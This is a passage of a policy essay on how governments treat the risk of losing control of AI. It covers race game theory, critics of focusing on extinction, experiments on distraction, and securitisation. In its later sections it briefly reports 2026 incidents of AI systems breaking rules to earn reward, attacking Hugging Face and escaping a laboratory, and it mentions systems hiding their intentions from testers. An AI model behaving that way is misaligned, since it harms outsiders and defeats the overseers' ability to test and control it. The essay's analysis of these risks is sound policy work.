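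Doubt about the evidence best explains when governments address these risks. In 2016 the White House's science council thought long-term concerns should have little effect on policy. After the incidents of summer 2026, Trump signed an accord with six companies, Burnham announced his guardrails, and India's IT minister decided that AI's risks justified a law. The British strategy of 2021 and the Chinese framework of 2024 are exceptions, because both discussed loss of control before any such incident. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but British officials wrote about the danger in 2021 despite raising that objection themselves.

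What officials believe about AI's future may matter as much as how worried they are. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) divides expert opinion into three groups. Believers in "dominance" think the first country to build superintelligence will control it and gain overwhelming power. Believers in "extinction" think people will lose control of it. Believers in "replacement" expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing order. Only the extinction view leads naturally to a strategy that puts extinction first. The American plan's talk of "global dominance" is close to the dominance view, although it may refer to markets and technical standards rather than to superintelligence. India's guidelines mostly reflect the replacement view.

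Lack of staff and tools is an obstacle in many African ministries, and some writers go further and call AI safety a luxury good. That shortage cannot explain American policy, because the United States could easily afford a larger testing centre. Rich countries lack tools too, as the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute admitted in their letter. But a government without the tools can still pay for research, so lacking them is a poor reason to leave these risks out of a national strategy.

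So many rules are voluntary because of company influence. American executives lobbied Trump directly, and his June order was milder than the draft. In Britain, the institute needs companies' permission to test their models. Yet the heads of three AI companies helped persuade Rishi Sunak that the danger was serious. Companies may have weakened the rules, but they did not keep governments from discussing the danger.

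The last explanation is partly right for Britain, where the 2025 action plan adds nothing on catastrophic risk but the institute tests for loss of control. It fits the United States less well, because the National Security Agency's classified tests under the June order cover only hacking. Other secret documents may cover more, but outsiders cannot check. Both governments' published documents cover threats from hostile people more fully than loss of control over models.

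Doubt and unfamiliarity therefore seem to best explain why governments leave these risks out, especially in the older strategies. Where governments accept the danger is real, fear of a race and pressure from companies better explain why they have not adopted binding rules.

### The race as a game

Many American officials and executives describe AI as a contest with one winner. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also cite a congressional commission on China, which in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. If there can be only one winner, slowing down looks irrational even to a government that fears disaster.

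Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, shows why. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause for maximum safety. In one case, the countries are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one races, it wins about 82 per cent of the time. Winning is always safe for a country that paused, but one that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the superintelligence, which harms both countries equally.

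A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. A catastrophe costs *C*, so a value of 4 means that catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good. A country's expected payoff is then its chance of a safe win minus *C* times the chance of catastrophe. The table gives A's payoff for three values of *C*:

| Choices | A's chance of a safe win | Chance of catastrophe | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
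| Both pause | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A races, B pauses | 69% | 12% | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| A pauses, B races | 18% | 12% | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 42.5% | 15% | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 0.57 by racing instead of 0.50, and if B races, A gets 0.28 instead of 0.06. B is in the same position, so both race and get 0.28, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each make the best choice for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A promise to pause would not help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

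### When catastrophe costs more than losing

The result changes when catastrophe is much worse than losing. At *C* = 4, A should still race if B races, since −0.18 is better than −0.31. But if B pauses, A should pause too, because 0.50 is better than 0.20. Neither country now gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps. They still need a way to convince each other that they will pause, such as inspections. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust".

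At *C* = 10, pausing is better even if the rival races. The margin is small (−1.04 against −1.08) because pausing alone only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent. Under the paper's formulas, these equal rivals both race when *C* is below about 1.6, and both pause without needing an agreement when it is above about 8.9.

If the loser shares in AI's benefits, so that losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the turning points fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A promise to share those benefits could therefore make a pause easier to agree on.

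The game changes again if one country is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of contests in which both make the same choice. At *C* = 2, the leader should pause whatever its rival does, but the laggard should race, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". At *C* = 4, the laggard should pause as well. If the United States is as far ahead of China as Trump says, he has more reason to pause under this model, provided he thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough.

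That condition is the argument's main weakness as a prediction. Anyone who believes that racing brings a 15 per cent chance of extinction will probably put *C* far above 10. But governments act on what they believe, and a president who says he has no concerns about extinction is weighing different payoffs. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' fear is growing, citing opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order and the new safety institutes. Trump has since revoked the order, and Britain and the United States have dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. The accord and the US-China dialogue of autumn 2026 are better evidence for their claim, though neither slows development.

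Roussel and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. It includes only two countries, and the researchers expect that adding more would make a pause harder to sustain. Each country chooses once, either to race or to pause, and acts as one rational person, without elections or companies pursuing their own interests. The race ends when the first superintelligence appears. The researchers base their 15 per cent risk estimate on expert surveys that didn't ask about the choice between racing and pausing.

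The assumption that pausing removes all danger is also optimistic, given what the British institute's directors wrote about current techniques. In the model, two countries that pause still compete, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely. Under a lasting ban, by contrast, neither would build it, and a country that cheated would have no competitor. If both valued the status quo at 0.5, a country would gain by cheating until *C* reached about 2.3, instead of 1.6.

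The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Its argument still refutes the claim that self-interest always requires racing. Whether self-interest requires a pause depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be, and the model takes both as given.

Governments could also reject the idea that the AI race has a single finishing line. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND Corporation, argues that countries compete over years of net benefits, after subtracting the damage from accidents and misuse. Suppose one country earns 100 a year from advanced AI and loses 30 of it to incidents. A rival that starts two years later, earns the same and loses only 10 will catch up nine years after the first country started.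 This is a good reason to include safety in a growth strategy. It does not apply if the first country can use superintelligence to disable its rival, or if the first serious accident is so severe that there is no recovery.

### The case for leaving extinction out

Some critics think governments already pay too much attention to extinction. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but object to making superintelligence the centre of the debate. They make four main criticisms:

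- **Inevitability.** Talk of superintelligence treats its arrival as certain. Governments then ask how to make it safe and stop asking whether anyone should build it.
- **False precision.** A coin has a measurable chance of landing heads, but a probability of extinction is an expert's opinion. Multiplying even 1 per cent by countless future generations produces a number so large that no present harm can compete with it.
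- **False neutrality.** Almost everyone opposes extinction, so putting it first looks impartial. The calculation still favours harms that are easy to count over dignity, justice and rights.
- **Company interests.** Warnings about a distant disaster cost AI companies little. If AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter.

They add that the usual calculations may overlook slower routes to disaster. Human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a serious threat. They consider this about as plausible as an AI system turning on its makers.

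In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the academic case for existential risk. They searched two large databases of peer-reviewed research in September 2024 and found 233 entries. They removed duplicates and papers that did not focus on the subject, and at least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81.

They found that many of the 81 papers treat AI as a competitor of humanity and use its success at games or tests as evidence of general ability. Many also assume that AI will become conscious or self-aware, without explaining how. Estimates of probability are common, and one paper suggests that building AI agents on language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Almost none of the papers discusses the chips, electricity, money and political conditions that advanced AI would need. In one exception, the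 philosopher David Thorstad argues that physical limits and falling research productivity make runaway growth in AI's abilities unlikely.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that such scenarios are "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise. They want officials to ask who is making a claim, what they stand to gain, and which material conditions the scenario depends on. These are good questions for a ministry to ask anyone who predicts disaster or abundance.

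Another objection concerns whose suffering counts. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy countries for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It points to the damage misinformation had already done in Kenya before large language models arrived.

### Replies to the critics

The case for preparing against extinction can be made without counting future generations, because a 1 per cent chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The 1 per cent is an opinion, but so is any estimate of the chance of nuclear war, and governments plan for nuclear war. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, argues that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the bar for taking it seriously.

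Some AI executives can be accused of treating AI's development as inevitable, but not everyone who warns of extinction does so. The Future of Life Institute, which Loi and colleagues name among the influential organisations in this field, wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A prohibition makes sense only if people can choose not to build it. It would also cost AI companies a great deal, so their interests do not explain every warning or proposed remedy.

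The review by Bareis and colleagues gives reason to distrust many of the 81 papers, but much less reason to think the danger is small, since bad arguments can have true conclusions. The researchers also say that these scenarios can be neither proved nor disproved, which fits poorly with their verdict. Their search terms would miss a technical paper on models that resist shutdown if it did not mention existential risk or uncontrollable AI. And a warning about loss of control need not assume consciousness, since, as Rendall and colleagues point out, a system can follow a complex strategy whether or not it experiences anything.

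Part of the argument can be tested against the 2026 incidents. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations into these incidents as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn a reward. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for results they can measure, and a capable model may earn the reward in a way they never intended. The attack on Hugging Face shows that such behaviour can harm outsiders. The attack involved no hatred of people, and the developer did not prevent it.

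The incidents do not show that AI systems want power, that they would resist a determined effort to stop them, or that their abilities will soon grow without limit. Hugging Face defended itself successfully, and intrusions were very rare in Anthropic's own test runs. Thorstad's doubts about runaway growth therefore remain. The incidents also partly support AlgorithmWatch's argument that highly capable models already need urgent regulation. Requiring developers to secure their tests and report escapes would be justified even if superintelligence never arrived.

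In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) rejects the choice between present harms and existential ones. He considers a future in which AI causes several harms that worsen one another, including disinformation, cyberattacks and concentrated wealth. For example, a cyberattack might disable a country's hospitals while fake messages persuade people to distrust emergency instructions. Enough of these interactions could destroy humanity's prospects without any AI system seizing power. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate. If he is right, AlgorithmWatch's work on rights and elections also reduces existential risk.

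On balance, the critics argue well that extinction should not rank above all other risks, but their case for leaving it out is weak. A strategy could cover it in one paragraph that names a testing body and requires incident reports, and still spend most of its pages on jobs, rights and public services. A ministry could write that paragraph without settling on a probability of extinction.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

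A House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings distract the public. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, two in the United States and one split equally between the United States and Britain.

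One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, with short introductory texts. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style differences would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

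Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people also rated AI as more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

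In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the many comparisons in the study, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. There is good evidence that a few headlines don't distract individual readers, but people may respond differently to years of news coverage. The LessWrong forum post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* therefore overstates the findings when it takes the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

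The experiments are even weaker evidence about governments. Participants could worry about several risks at once and give every one a high score, but a ministry with ten specialists has to decide what they will work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

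The country cases give mixed evidence on whether attention to existential risk distracts from present harms. Britain's institute stopped focusing on bias in 2025, which looks like distraction, but it turned to crime and weapons rather than extinction. In 2026 the European Union postponed rules that protect job applicants but kept its rules on frontier models on schedule. That also fits the distraction theory, although the Commission presented the delay as simplification. In American federal documents, by contrast, unfair discrimination appears more than twice as often as AI pursuing its own goals. Loi and colleagues note that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave $336 million to AI safety research, but nobody knows whether it would otherwise have spent the money on present harms.

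### When AI becomes a security matter

In Britain and the United States, attention to security has so far displaced more other concerns about AI than attention to extinction has. Political scientists call it "securitisation" when leaders persuade an audience that something threatens survival and therefore justifies exceptional measures. That may mean the survival of a state, so an "existential threat" in this theory need not endanger humanity. The term also applies whether or not the threat is real.

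Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and the press. They distinguish two ways of treating AI as a security issue. Officials who think in terms of threats look for an enemy, and may justify secrecy and freedom from normal constraints. Those who think in terms of risk look for conditions that could lead to harm, and prefer precautions and safety margins. Both differ from normal politics, in which a government weighs safety against other goals such as growth.

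The two researchers marked passages by subject and counted which subjects occurred together. Regulation occurred with risk 66 times but with an adversary only once, while militarisation occurred with an adversary 18 times. These counts come from 25 selected texts, so they describe the sample rather than American policy as a whole, but they suggest that officials who have an enemy in mind rarely think of regulation. President Biden's 2023 order mostly used the language of risk. Trump's June 2026 order, issued after the study, is closer to the language of threat because it puts an intelligence agency in charge.

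Treating AI risks as security threats can draw attention to them quickly. Even Trump, who dismisses the danger of extinction, signed an order on AI-enabled hacking. In Britain, the AI Safety Institute gained money and closer ties to the intelligence services after it was renamed the AI Security Institute.

The same process can narrow attention to rivals. Export controls and checks on foreign models would not have stopped OpenAI's agents. When a model escapes from an American laboratory, no enemy is responsible, and the government may be relying on the company that built it to beat those rivals. If the White House also keeps its testing framework secret, outside scientists cannot check whether the tests would detect a system that hides its intentions.

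Rivalry can also hinder the cooperation that a global danger requires. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that some experts present AI as a threat to all humanity, which calls for joint action, while governments present it as a threat from other countries. The two views can coexist, as they did in November 2026, when the United States tightened chip restrictions while holding talks with China on AI safety. The two researchers prefer to manage AI's risks through ordinary policy, which they think makes cooperation easier to sustain. But ordinary lawmaking may be too slow for a technology that changes within months.

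Governments could use security agencies for the tests that need them without keeping all the results secret. Instructions for making a pathogen should stay classified, but there is usually no need to classify findings about whether a model tried to copy itself and whether its developer noticed. Britain's institute works with the intelligence services and still publishes reports on frontier AI. The United States could require its own testers to publish findings on loss of control, with the dangerous technical details removed.
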